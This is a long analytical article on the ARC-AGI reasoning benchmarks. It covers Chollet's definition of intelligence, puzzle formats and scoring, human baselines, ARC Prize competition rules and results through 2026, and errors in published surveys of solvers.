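# ARC-AGI solvers across three benchmark versions: what the surveys and the ARC Prize competitions show about measuring general reasoning

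## The puzzles and how they are scored

ARC-AGI, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle tests for AI systems. A typical puzzle shows a few small coloured grids, each next to a changed version of itself. The solver must work out the rule behind the change and apply it to a new grid. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first collection of these puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 (2025) also consists of grid puzzles, while ARC-AGI-3 consists of games. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, now maintains the series and runs a prize competition based on it.

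The puzzles became well known because they require almost no knowledge. People without training solve most of them, but *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025), the paper that presents the second version, reports that the best AI score on the first version was still only about 34% in early 2024.

### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging AI by its skill at particular tasks. Skill at chess is fair evidence of a person's intelligence, because a strong player must have learned the game using abilities that are useful for many other things. The same inference fails for a machine, because its developers can write their own knowledge of chess into the program or train it on as many games as they can generate. Chollet wrote that developers can "buy" skill in these ways, and the machine may still be unable to learn anything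 else.

He therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill at unfamiliar tasks. The measure takes account of what the system knew at the start (its priors), how much relevant information it received while learning (its experience), and how far the test departs from what it practised (generalisation difficulty). Schematically, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

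and intelligence is the average over a stated range of tasks, weighted by how much the evaluator values each one. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same practice, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

To make the terms exact, Chollet borrowed from algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of computer programs. Write H(x) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and H(x | y) for the shortest program that does so when it has y to work from. Let S be the shortest program that solves a task to the required standard, T the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples, and M the learning system before training. Then:

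- generalisation difficulty = H(S | T, M) ÷ H(S)
- priors = [H(S) − H(S | M)] ÷ H(S)

Priors close to 1 mean that the system contained nearly the whole solution before it saw an example. Generalisation difficulty close to 0 means that a program fitted to the examples, together with what the system already contained, needs almost no editing to pass the test. Experience is a similar fraction, summed over the training steps, that measures how much the new data at each step shorten the program still needed to reach S.

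No general procedure can find the shortest program for a given output, so nobody can compute these quantities exactly. Chollet offered the formula as a guide for building tests, not as the one true definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a critical dialogue on the proposal, grants that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but questions whether everything people mean by the word reduces to it.

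As a guide, though, the formula gives fairly definite instructions. If a test holds priors and experience roughly constant and uses only new tasks, then plain success on it starts to be informative about efficiency. For the priors Chollet turned to Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what humans know innately. It has four parts:

- **Objects:** things hold together, persist when something hides them, and act on each other by contact.
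- **Goals:** some things move with a purpose, as when a line turns at each obstacle on its way to a target.
- **Number:** small quantities can be counted, compared and added. In the puzzles they stay below about ten.
- **Space:** shapes have symmetry, orientation, an inside and an outside.

The puzzles contain no language, arrows or pictures of cats, since people have to learn these. Each puzzle gives only a handful of examples of its rule, which limits a solver's experience with that rule. Chollet also avoided generating most of the puzzles with a program, because a solver could then reverse-engineer the program and solve every puzzle it produced.

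An ARC score is the share of puzzles solved, not a value of the formula. It reflects efficiency only to the extent that the solver started with modest priors and little practice. Chollet admitted in 2019 that the benchmark did not quantify the generalisation difficulty of any puzzle. He added that nobody had yet shown that scores predict performance on anything else, and that the thousand puzzles might overlap enough to allow shortcuts.

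### Format and scoring

A grid is a rectangle of cells, from 1×1 to 30×30. Each cell has one of ten colours, which the data files store as the digits 0 to 9. Most puzzles have two to five example pairs, about three on average, and one test input, though some have two or more test inputs.

The solver sees the input and output of every example pair but only the input of the test. It must work out the whole test output, including its height and width. ARC Prize's *Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence v2 (ARC-AGI-2)*, the official description of the data, counts a puzzle as solved only when every cell of every test output is correct, with no partial credit.

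Solvers get two attempts at each test input, down from three in Chollet's original rules. When it launched the second version, ARC Prize (2025) explained that some puzzles are openly ambiguous and take two guesses to settle. The second attempt also covers ambiguities and mistakes that the designers missed.

### One puzzle, solved by induction and by transduction

Here is a small invented puzzle, with 0 for the black background and other digits for colours.

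```
Example 1             Example 2             Test

2 0 0      0 0 2      0 4 0      0 0 4      6 7 0
0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      0 0 0  ->  0 0 0      0 0 0  ->  ?
3 0 0      0 0 3      5 0 0      0 0 5      0 8 0
```

Induction means finding an explicit rule or program that reproduces the examples, then running it on the test input. A solver might first try "mirror each row", which works for the first example but fails on the second, where mirroring would leave the 4 in the middle column. The rule "paint the last cell of each row with that row's colour and clear the rest" fits both examples, and so does "slide every coloured cell to the right until it meets the edge or another coloured cell".

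On the test input these two surviving programs disagree, because the top row now holds two colours. The painting program has room for only one of them and returns something like 0 0 7. The sliding program returns 0 6 7. A solver that takes coloured cells for solid objects, which do not vanish or pass through each other, will prefer to slide them, and that gives the intended answer:

```
0 6 7
0 0 0
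0 0 8
```

The solver can use the painting program's grid as its second attempt. This case also shows generalisation difficulty, because a program can fit every example and still need editing before it solves the test.

Transduction means predicting the output grid directly, without writing down a rule. A language model can read the whole puzzle as a string of digits and then generate the nine digits of the output grid, choosing each by the probability it assigns given everything before it. A model trained on many puzzles about falling and sliding might give 0 6 7 the highest probability for the top row and 0 0 7 a lower one. The most likely complete grid becomes the first attempt, and the second most likely becomes the second.

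The final answer is the same with induction or transduction, but only induction produces a program that the solver can run on the examples and discard if it fails. Transduction, however, does not require a programming language in which the rule is short enough to find.

*ARC Prize 2024* (2024), the technical report on that year's competition, defines the two approaches in these terms and reports that they solved markedly different sets of puzzles. At the time, the best entries using either approach alone scored around 40% on ARC-AGI-1, and all the top scores came from combining the two.

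### Public, semi-private and private sets

A puzzle tests whether a solver can adapt to something new only if the solver hasn't seen it before, so much of the benchmark is designed to keep puzzles hidden. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-1*, the official page for the first version, lists 400 public training puzzles, 400 public evaluation puzzles, 100 semi-private puzzles and 100 private puzzles. For the second version, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2* lists 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each.

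Anyone can download the public sets and use them to build and compare solvers. The sets offer no protection against memorisation, because their answers are online and can end up in a model's training data. Developers can also tune a system to these puzzles, deliberately or not.

The semi-private set exists because commercial models run on their owners' computers. To test one, the foundation has to send the puzzles to the company, which could in principle keep them. The foundation therefore tests these models on the semi-private set, accepting some risk of leakage to protect the private puzzles, and publishes the results on its verified leaderboard. It added the set in mid-2024, when interest in testing closed models had grown.

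The private set appears only in the Kaggle track, the prize competition on Kaggle, where entries run offline under a compute limit. No outside company receives these puzzles, and developers cannot study them or hard-code the answers.

Even when puzzles are hidden, a team can learn a little about them each time it changes its program and sees how its score changes. The organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in every ARC-AGI-1 competition from 2020 to 2024, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received about 10,000 scores on them. Since 2025, the live ranking has used the semi-private set, and private scores appear once, after the competition closes.

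### What ARC-AGI-2 was meant to fix

Chollet and colleagues found other faults in the first version besides leakage. The best entry in the 2020 competition solved 20% of the private puzzles, but all the entries combined solved 49%, mostly by brute-force search through many possible programs. Nearly half of the private puzzles could therefore be solved with computing power rather than reasoning. The public evaluation puzzles were also easier than the private ones, so a score on one set was a poor guide to the other. Able people solved more than 97% of the puzzles without much effort, so the test could not distinguish between strong reasoners.

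ARC-AGI-2 keeps the grids and the scoring. Its designers removed from the evaluation sets every puzzle that a 2020 entry had solved, and they favoured larger grids with more objects. They also built the new puzzles around combinations of rules, in four patterns:

- **Several rules at once.** In one puzzle the solver crops the grid to a framed area, rescales the coloured shapes and fits each into the hole that matches it.
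- **Rules in sequence.** The right place for each object depends on where the previous one went, so there is no way to jump to the end.
- **Rules that depend on context.** Shapes stack up on the left or the right according to the colour of their outline.
- **Symbols defined inside the puzzle.** A coloured rectangle with three holes, say, gives the colour for every shape that has three holes.

They then sorted the puzzles so that average human accuracy on the public, semi-private and private sets differed by no more than one percentage point. A much higher score on the public set than on the others now suggests that a system has overfitted.

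*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of solvers, describes ARC-AGI-3 as a set of interactive games in which an agent has to discover the goals and mechanics by exploring. The agent's score compares the number of actions it takes with a human baseline.

### How well people do

Claims that humans can solve all or nearly all of the puzzles in both grid versions refer to the share that at least one person solved. The average person solves a much smaller share.

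| Puzzles | Testers | Average accuracy | Puzzles solved by someone |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, public training | About 12 online workers per puzzle | 72.6% in two attempts, 76.2% in three | 98.8% in three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-1, public evaluation | About 10 online workers per puzzle | 60.2% in two attempts, 64.2% in three | 98.8% in three attempts |
| ARC-AGI-1, private | Two people | 97% and 98% | 100% between the two |
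| ARC-AGI-2, evaluation sets | 2 to 10 members of the public per puzzle | About 60% | 100%, by at least two people each |

The private-set row comes from *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026). It shows what two capable people can do, but little about how well people in general would do.

*H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2024) has the best human data on the first version. The study recruited 1,729 workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Most participants received five random puzzles, with three attempts at each and no time limit. They earned $10, plus $1 if they had solved a randomly chosen puzzle and described the solution adequately. An earlier study found human accuracy of 83.8%, but it tested only 40 of the training puzzles.

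About a quarter of the people in the evaluation-set group dropped out before finishing. The three-attempt average for that set ranges from 55.9% if their missing puzzles count as failures to 68.9% if they count as successes. LeGris and colleagues caution that such averages describe paid internet workers at a given rate of pay. They put more weight on the finding that 790 of the 800 puzzles were solved by at least one of the ten or so people who tried them.

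People average 76% or 77% on the easier training set of ARC-AGI-1, and this figure is often cited as average human performance on the benchmark. On the public evaluation set, LeGris and colleagues measured 64.2% with three attempts and 60.2% with the two that AI systems get. Vahdati and colleagues mistakenly give 77% for that set.

For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation ran its own in-person study. Chollet and colleagues report 407 participants in 515 sessions of 90 minutes. Participants received $115 to $150 per session, plus $5 per puzzle solved. Across all the candidate puzzles, including many left out of the final benchmark, 62% of attempts on a test grid succeeded. For the puzzles selected for the benchmark, the figure was 66%, or 75% when averaged puzzle by puzzle. ARC Prize listed 60% for the average tester in its launch table, and most later accounts repeat that number.

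The 100% figure partly results from how the designers selected the puzzles. They kept a candidate puzzle only if at least two people had solved it, or at least one of its test grids, within two attempts. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that this 100% therefore means something quite different from the 98% on the ARC-AGI-1 leaderboard, which a single person scored. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100% on the semi-private set.

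The two-person bar is low. If nine people try a puzzle and each has an even chance of solving it, the probability that at least two succeed is 98%. Even a puzzle that only one person in nine can solve has about a one-in-four chance of meeting it. A group can therefore meet the bar on nearly every puzzle even if each member fails half the time.

The same post uses a chart in the ARC-AGI-2 paper to estimate the average human score on the semi-private set at 53% or lower, below the official 60%. Its author suspects that some puzzles have more than one defensible answer. The study's design may also have lowered scores, since participants were timed and paid per puzzle, which rewarded skipping the hard ones. These are conjectures, but they suggest that 60% is a rough estimate of what people can do, not a ceiling.

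It is also unclear how much harder the second version is for people. The launch post promised "the same relative ease for humans", and the two-attempt averages, 60.2% on the first version's public evaluation set and about 60% on the second version, seem to support this. But the first version was tested on online workers paid a nearly flat fee, and the second on people in a conference room earning $5 a puzzle, so the similar scores may be a coincidence.

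The second version's puzzles probably take people longer to think through than the first's, but the published measurements do not support the tenfold difference in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which gives about 30 seconds for a puzzle from the first version and 300 for one from the second. The ARC-AGI-2 study recorded an average of 2.7 minutes. LeGris and colleagues found that participants spent more than four minutes per attempt on the first version's training puzzles, but most of that time went to working the interface, and each correct answer took about a minute of thinking.

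## What the competition rules measure

Chollet's formula divides skill by what a solver already knew and how much it practised, but the ARC competitions limit neither. A team may spend months generating practice puzzles and may build on any model with an open licence. The organisers control only the final run, in which each solver attempts hidden puzzles on a fixed type of computer with no internet access. The time limit for this run has been twelve hours in the grid contests since 2024.

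The competition rules hold the hardware constant because many solvers improve just by trying more candidate answers. *ARC Prize 2024* cites Ryan Greenblatt's solver, which used a language model to write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and scored about 42%. The paper estimates that the same approach would reach 85% if it generated, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per puzzle, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 puzzles. If this extrapolation is even roughly right, a score means little unless we also know how much compute the solver used.

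### Hardware, time and hidden puzzles

Before the ARC Prize, Kaggle hosted a contest in 2020 with $20,000 in prizes, and two ARCathons followed in 2022 and 2023 with $100,000 each. All three contests used the 100 private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1. The 2024 report lists their prizes but not their hardware limits, so it is hard to tell how much of the early progress came from extra computing power.

The limits are clear from 2024 onward. Each entry that year had up to twelve hours to attempt the 100 private puzzles, or about seven minutes per puzzle. It ran on a machine with one Nvidia P100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs neural networks. The organisers valued the computing at about $10 per entry.

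In 2025 the foundation moved to ARC-AGI-2 and to a machine with four Nvidia L4 GPUs. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), a paper on a small language model built for the contest, gives the limit as twelve hours for 240 puzzles, with every run covering both the 120 semi-private and the 120 private puzzles. Chollet and colleagues described the change as double the compute of 2024 and valued a run at about $50, five times the earlier figure. Because there were also more puzzles, the budget per puzzle rose only from about 10 cents to about 21 cents, which is consistent with their description.

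The limits for ARC-AGI-2 did not change in 2026. Nguyen and Trinh (2026) again describe four L4 GPUs, twelve hours and 240 hidden puzzles in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, an account of their own entries. The new ARC-AGI-3 contest used different hardware. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), a paper on one of its entries, reports a single Nvidia RTX PRO 6000, and the ARC Prize guide for contestants reserves RTX 6000 hardware for that contest.

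Without internet access, a solver cannot call GPT, Claude or any other model that runs on its owner's computers, so entrants have to use models that fit on the contest machine.

### Prizes and the open-source condition

For 2024 the foundation offered a $600,000 grand prize to the first team to reach 85% on the private set, but no team did. The foundation also set aside $50,000 for the best scores and $75,000 for papers.

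The team MindsAI had the highest score that year, 55.5%, but first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Only teams that published their code could win, and MindsAI chose not to. Two MindsAI members, Cole and Osman, later explained in *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025) how they trained a network further on each test puzzle and combined its answers to altered copies of the puzzle.

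The foundation tightened the condition for 2025 by requiring teams to release their code before they learned their official private scores. Teams could no longer wait for those scores before deciding whether to share. A team's own work needed a licence that gives up nearly all rights, such as CC0 or MIT-0, while components by other people needed only an ordinary open-source licence. MindsAI finished third that year, and its solution is public.

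Nobody claimed the 2025 grand prize of $700,000, which up to five teams scoring above 85% could have shared. Entries also had to cost about $2.50 or less per puzzle, though the hardware limit already kept them far below that.

Accounts of the 2026 grand prize for ARC-AGI-2 conflict. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, a press report on the results, wrote that a score of 85% unlocked it. Under the rules ARC Prize published in *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, the $275,000 grand prize was for the best write-up of a solution, which judges would mark from 0 to 5 on each of six criteria. The rules set no minimum accuracy for it. Another $275,000 was for the eight highest scores, and 85% mattered only for a separate $150,000 bonus.

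Some of the confusion may come from a version of ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* from before the March launch. In it, the foundation said the grand prize would go to the top score because this was the last year of ARC-AGI-2 on Kaggle. First place was worth $425,000, and the bonus for passing 85% was $200,000. Neither version made the grand prize depend on reaching 85%.

EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that the prize still went to the top scorer, Yi-Chia Chen, who competed under the name Fields Model. The published rules promised the bonus to the first eligible solution above 85%, but Faisal reports that four teams passed that mark and shared the money.

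The threshold on ARC-AGI-3 was much stricter. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition* offered $700,000 for a score of 100%, $75,000 for the top scores, and $75,000 for teams that released their code partway through the contest. The best entry reached 72.56%, so the $700,000 prize carries over to the next annual contest.

### The winning scores

| Contest | Version | Best private score | Winner | Teams | Entries | Papers |
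|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaggle 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | 20% | icecuber | – | – | – |
| ARCathon 2023 | ARC-AGI-1 | 33% | MindsAI | – | – | – |
| ARC Prize 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | 55.5% (MindsAI, ineligible) | the ARChitects, 53.5% | 1,430 | 17,789 | 47 |
| ARC Prize 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | 24.03% | NVARC | 1,455 | 15,154 | 90 |
| ARC Prize 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% | Fields Model | 8,466 in both 2026 contests | 98,208 in both | 708 in both |
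| ARC Prize 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | 72.56% | Tufa Labs | as above | as above | as above |

The 2026 figures are from Faisal and the 2025 figures are from Chollet and colleagues. The earlier scores are from *ARC Prize 2024*, which gives the record as 33% at the end of the 2023 contest. A chart in the same report shows 34.3% just before the 2024 contest, which may be why some accounts give 34%.

These scores do not form a single trend. The drop from 55.5% to 24.03% came with harder puzzles and about twice the computing per puzzle, so it does not mean solvers got worse. The ARC-AGI-3 score depends on how many actions an agent takes and is not a share of puzzles solved.

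The rise from 24.03% to 91.25% is the cleanest comparison, because the benchmark version, hardware and time limit stayed the same. But the time limit applies only to the final run. Teams in 2026 could start from open models that did not exist a year earlier, and the rules do not count the cost of training those models. The increase therefore measures a year of progress in everything a team could load onto four L4 GPUs, including work that large companies had paid for.

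Kaggle's scoring is also slightly more lenient than the all-or-nothing rule in the official description of the data. A puzzle with two test inputs earns half a point if the solver gets one of them right. Chen's score of 91.25%, for example, is 109.5 points out of 120.

### Offline scores and verified scores

The verified leaderboard is for systems that the Kaggle rules exclude, and the contest's compute limit does not apply to it. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots each system's score against its cost per task. In the Kaggle track, every entrant has the same budget, and only the scores vary.

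Alibaba's open model Qwen3.8-27B has been tested in both settings. It scored 42.4% on the semi-private set in the foundation's test, which cost $0.45 per puzzle and had no twelve-hour limit. Nguyen and Trinh used the same model on the contest machine, where it can generate about 21 million tokens (short pieces of text) in twelve hours. That is roughly 62,000 tokens per test grid, enough for one long attempt but not two.

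The team's score on the same set of puzzles rose from 26.81% to 44.03%. The team had trained the model further on its own correct solutions, but most of the improvement came from how they used the twelve hours. They capped the length of the model's reasoning and started a long first attempt at every test grid before any second attempt. They also had the model write a program after each answer, which the system could check on the examples. An offline score therefore depends heavily on how well a team fits its solver to the machine. It can badly understate a model's ability, though enough engineering can close the gap.

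The gap between the two kinds of score has varied over the years. In 2024 the ARChitects scored 53.5% with about $10 of computing, almost equal to the best result on the less restricted leaderboard, 53.6%, where an entry could spend up to $10,000. *ARC Prize 2024* treats this as a sign that better algorithms matter a great deal and that massive computing may not be necessary. A year later, on the harder puzzles, spending seemed to matter more. The Kaggle winner scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle, while ARC Prize reported 37.6% at $2.20 for the best verified commercial model and 54% at $30 for a system that repeatedly revised a commercial model's answers.

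By late 2026 the scores were close again. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, against Chen's 91.25%. Each set has only 120 puzzles, so a score of about 91% would typically change by two or three points with a different selection of similar puzzles. The gap is too small to show with any confidence that the commercial model solves more puzzles of this kind.

The comparison is harder to make on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September 2026, in a test that cost $26,000. Tufa Labs later scored 72.56% in the offline contest. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games with general-purpose software around the model, while contestants could build their software specifically for ARC-AGI-3, so Tufa Labs' higher score does not show that it had the more capable model. *Transforming Integer Grids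 to Spatial Intuition* also cautions against comparing offline entries directly with commercial models. Its agent scored 16.53% on the contest's hidden games, which the paper reports separately from the agent's results on individual public games.

Commercial models and Kaggle entries differ in purpose and openness as well as cost. A high verified score for a commercial model at least describes a system that people also use for other work. A Kaggle entry is usually built for ARC and may be useless for anything else. Its code is open, though, so other people can rerun it and find out why it worked, which nobody outside the company can do with a closed model.

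The verified leaderboard shows how well today's best AI can solve these puzzles, while the Kaggle score is better evidence of what people can achieve with openly available methods and a small budget.

### Repeated submissions and ensembles

Contestants never see the hidden puzzles, but they can submit more than once. According to the ARC Prize guide for ARC-AGI-3, Kaggle first runs a team's code to check that it works. When the team submits, Kaggle runs the code again on the hidden games and reports a score. Each submission counts toward the team's daily limit.

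Teams averaged about 12 entries each in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, so the much larger total in 2026 came from more teams rather than more attempts per team. The most active teams make far more entries than average. Nguyen and Trinh, for example, report 189 scored runs.

A team can climb the live ranking without improving its solver by submitting it many times, because scores vary by chance. Nguyen and Trinh submitted identical versions of one solver several times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 1.94 percentage points. If such scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten identical runs will on average be about 3 points above the solver's true mean, and the best of a hundred nearly 5 points above it.

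Private scores, which appear only once, are a partial check on this. An undated high-score list from Chollet and colleagues shows how some teams stood in 2025 before the final results. Every team that appears in both places did worse in the final table:

- The ARChitects went from 16.94% to 16.53%.
- MindsAI went from 15.42% to 12.64%.
- Guillermo Barbadillo went from 11.94% to 6.53%.

NVARC, which is not on that list, had reported 27.64% on hidden puzzles but finished with 24.03%. Lucky runs or tuning a solver to the live scores would produce this pattern. With four teams and 120 puzzles, chance differences between the two sets could also explain much of it. The company Giotto.ai led the undated list with 27.08% but is missing from the table of winners.

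Contestants also gain by combining solvers. As early as 2020, the entries together solved more than twice as many private puzzles as the best one did alone. Two different methods can supply one attempt each, and a fast method adds almost no running time. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a solver without neural networks that processes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes. Case and Danger added it to NVARC's published solution and scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard.

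Case and Danger's conclusion that the combination is better than either part alone is plausible, but this score is weak evidence for it. NVARC's released model averaged 28.96% in Nguyen and Trinh's runs, so the gain is about 2.6 points, which is not much more than the usual difference between two identical runs.

Scores also depend on how well a team fits its model to the hardware. Nguyen and Trinh's best score, 56.67%, came from a larger model that at first left little working memory on the four L4 GPUs. They removed over 40% of its specialised sub-networks and compressed some of the stored data, which together let the machine hold 3.6 times as much text in memory and work on more puzzles at once. This skilled engineering may help others run large models on cheap machines, but it raised the score without making the model any better at working out an unfamiliar rule.

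### Open code and papers

The open-source condition lets entrants build on the previous year's winning systems. NVARC built its 2025 entry on the ARChitects' winning system from 2024. Nguyen and Trinh then built on NVARC, as did Case and Danger.

ARC Prize gave its first ARC-AGI-3 milestone prize to Tufa Labs in June 2026 for an agent called the Duck, whose code then became available to every competitor. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* compares a new agent with the Duck, running both on the same GPU with the same open model. Such a controlled comparison is rarely possible with commercial systems.

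The paper prizes reward ideas that do not yet score well. The 2025 criteria were accuracy, universality, progress, theory, completeness and novelty, all weighted equally. First prize went to a paper on a very small network that scored 8% on ARC-AGI-2, a third of the winning Kaggle entry's score. For 2026, ARC Prize's *Paper Prize* still required authors to link each paper to a Kaggle entry, but the entry did not need a high score.

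The number of papers grew from 90 to 708 between those two years. Some of that growth must be due to the prize money for papers, which the foundation raised from a total of $75,000 to $450,000. The number of teams also grew nearly sixfold.

Papers also record failures, which a ranking of best scores omits. Nguyen and Trinh generated 95,993 synthetic puzzles from 12,000 rules and checked that the rules really differed and that simple shortcuts did not work. None of the grid-predicting models they trained on synthetic puzzles beat the one they trained on 1,920 real puzzles.

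## How the surveys collect and compare solvers

Most solvers in research papers have no official score, so they don't appear in the prize rankings. Two literature surveys try to compare them. A March 2026 survey by Vahdati and colleagues covers 82 approaches across all three versions of the benchmark. *Abstraction and Reasoning Abilities in Artificial Intelligence* (Zinkevich, 2025) reviews about 60 publications and examines which solvers would work well together. Both surveys rely heavily on scores that researchers measured themselves, and both contain errors of their own.

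### The classes in the 2026 survey

Vahdati and colleagues sort solvers into four classes: induction, transduction, test-time adaptation, and hybrids. Test-time adaptation covers systems that adjust to each puzzle, for example through test-time training, which updates a model's weights on the puzzle's example pairs. Most hybrids search for a program and also adapt to the puzzle.

The survey covers work from 2019 to February 2026, and a supplement explains how papers were selected. Its score charts exclude methods that cannot handle the full benchmark, results on fewer than 100 puzzles (50 for ARC-AGI-2), and systems that pool many models or agents until accuracy comes close to 100%. These exclusions left 59 papers. Only 15 papers had results for ARC-AGI-2, and three had results for ARC-AGI-3.

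A separate table lists representative systems and their scores on ARC-AGI-1. Averaging those scores, and counting a range such as 50–58% at its midpoint, gives:

| Class | Systems listed | Average | Lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 6 | 50% | 15.1% to 79.3% |
| Transduction | 4 | 38% | 13.4% to 80.0% |
| Test-time adaptation | 3 | 42% | 12–16% to 71.6% |
| Hybrid | 6 | 65% | 47.1% to 79.6% |

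Vahdati and colleagues conclude that a solver's class limits how high it can score. They put the limit at about 40% for pure transduction and 80% for pure induction, with hybrids reaching 80% to 94%. But they also report that scores within the inductive class have a standard deviation of 27.4 percentage points, while the class averages differ by only about 15 points. They infer that how well a team builds its solver matters more than the solver's class, and the data support this inference much better than they support the limits.

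### Why the ceilings do not hold

The survey that reports a 40% ceiling on transduction also lists a transductive system, by Atzeni and colleagues (2023), that scored 80%. The 80% probably comes from a small test, because Vahdati and colleagues name six systems as the only ones to score 75% or more on at least 100 puzzles, and this one is not among them. Without it, the average for transduction falls from 38% to 23.5%. The best inductive system in the table, at 79.3%, is also missing from the list of six, so the ceiling on induction may come from a small test too.

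The 40% figure does not hold even if the 80% entry is removed. Chollet and colleagues report 45% for the Tiny Recursive Model, a very small network that predicts output grids directly. Vahdati and colleagues also quote the 45%, and they classify the earlier network that the model builds on, which scored 40.3%, as transduction.

The ceiling also depends on how test-time training is classified. The ARChitects' system predicts grids directly after training on each puzzle, and the survey lists it under test-time adaptation with a score of 71.6%. Zinkevich classed five of the six test-time training papers in the earlier review as transduction. If Vahdati and colleagues had done the same, their highest reliable score for transduction would have been above 70%.

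*ARC-AGI 2025* (2025), an informal research review, argues that the line between induction and transduction is not well defined. A network's weights can be seen as a program, so adjusting them to reproduce the examples is a kind of program search, though the resulting program is hard to read. Language models that reason at length before answering also blur the line. This is a fair objection to averaging results by class, since a few debatable classifications can change the ranking.

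In *ARC Prize 2024* the 40% figure was a record for one year, and it applied to induction as much as to transduction.

The hybrids' lead is doubtful for a different reason. Their highest score, 94.5%, comes from an ensemble that Johan Land built in 2026 from three commercial models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Opus 4.5. Many of the systems it is compared with are years older and used much weaker models. Even in the table of representative systems, five of the six hybrids date from 2025, while the inductive systems go back to 2022. Another hybrid, ANPL (75%), is an interactive programming tool in which a human user helps break the problem into steps.

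Vahdati and colleagues also say that every system above 70% adapts at test time. They define adaptation as fine-tuning, changing the prompts or adapting the search for each puzzle, which covers nearly any solver that tries a second idea when the first fails. Chollet and colleagues make a narrower, better-supported claim, crediting test-time training with the top scores in the 2024 and 2025 prize competitions, which used hidden puzzles.

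### The number and choice of puzzles

Systems tested on fewer than 100 puzzles averaged 65.6%, compared with 38.8% for those tested on at least 100. Vahdati and colleagues describe this as a 70% inflation of scores and attribute it to chance, selective testing and undetected overfitting.

Chance can produce a misleading score on a small test. A system that can solve 40% of all puzzles has about a 9% chance of solving at least four out of five random ones, and the survey notes that many well-known results above 80% come from fewer than ten puzzles. But bad luck is as common as good luck, so chance alone would not raise a whole group's average. Either researchers picked puzzles that suited their methods, or they published mainly their good results, or the systems with small tests really were better. The two averages come from different systems, so they cannot show how much each of these contributed,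 but they are still a good reason to distrust a high score on a handful of puzzles.

Requiring at least 100 puzzles does not prevent selective testing either. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) compares its program-search solver with ARGA, a graph-based solver from 2022, on the 160 puzzles that ARGA's developers had used. The 2026 survey lists ARGA at 35.6%, which is 57 out of 160. If ARGA could solve only those 57 in a full set of 400, its score would be about 14%.

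The number of attempts varies too. In the comparisons in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, most systems had two attempts at each puzzle, but some older ones had three and GPT-4o had one. The paper also warns that 767 of the 1,000 puzzles in the ARC-AGI-2 training set come from ARC-AGI-1. The paper's solver got 304 of the 1,000 right, which is weak evidence of how it would do on new ARC-AGI-2 puzzles.

Vahdati and colleagues label the scores in their table of representative systems as results on the 400-puzzle public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. But elsewhere they say that two of the table's highest scores, Jeremy Berman's 79.6% and Eric Pang's 77.1%, come from 100 puzzles, the size of the semi-private set. The ARChitects' 71.6% in the same table is 18 points above their 53.5% on the private puzzles in 2024.

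### Public scores and semi-private scores

The comparison of public and semi-private scores on ARC-AGI-1 is the survey's clearest example of how pooling can mislead. The median is 25.6% for the 38 systems with public scores and 54.5% for the 18 with semi-private scores, but the two groups contain different systems. Companies with the strongest commercial models submitted them only to the semi-private test, while many weaker research systems have only public scores. The higher median therefore doesn't show that the semi-private puzzles are easier.

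Among systems with both scores, the semi-private score is usually lower. The average drop on ARC-AGI-1 is 10.8 points and the median is 6.1, so a few very large drops account for much of the average. A chart caption in the survey gives the range of drops as −5.0 to 37.8 points, which means that at least one system did better on the semi-private set. Another passage says that every system with both scores did between 5 and 38 points worse, apparently because it omits the minus sign.

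Vahdati and colleagues sometimes treat the drop as a sign of overfitting and sometimes attribute it to harder hidden puzzles. The harder puzzles probably account for a good part of it, since the public evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 were known to be easier than the private ones. The designers of ARC-AGI-2 matched the difficulty of its sets, and its average drop is only 2.0 points. The survey attributes this smaller drop to how few systems have both scores on ARC-AGI-2, which could also be right.

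The number of systems in the comparison is unclear. The survey variously says that three systems report both scores, that eight do so on ARC-AGI-1, that 11 of 82 papers do, and that 13 of 66 papers do. The eight and the 11 could both be right if the 11 includes ARC-AGI-2. But the count should not fall from 13 to 11 as the collection grows from 66 papers to 82, unless the counting criteria changed. All four figures support the survey's point that fewer than one paper in five lets readers compare the two scores.

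### Errors in the survey's history

Vahdati and colleagues write that no approach exceeded 20% between 2019 and 2023, but the official record had reached 33% by the end of 2023. Their charts show 39.0% for the 2020 contest winner, icecuber, on public puzzles and 78.8% for another system from the same year. Their table of representative systems includes scores of 75% and 80% from 2023.
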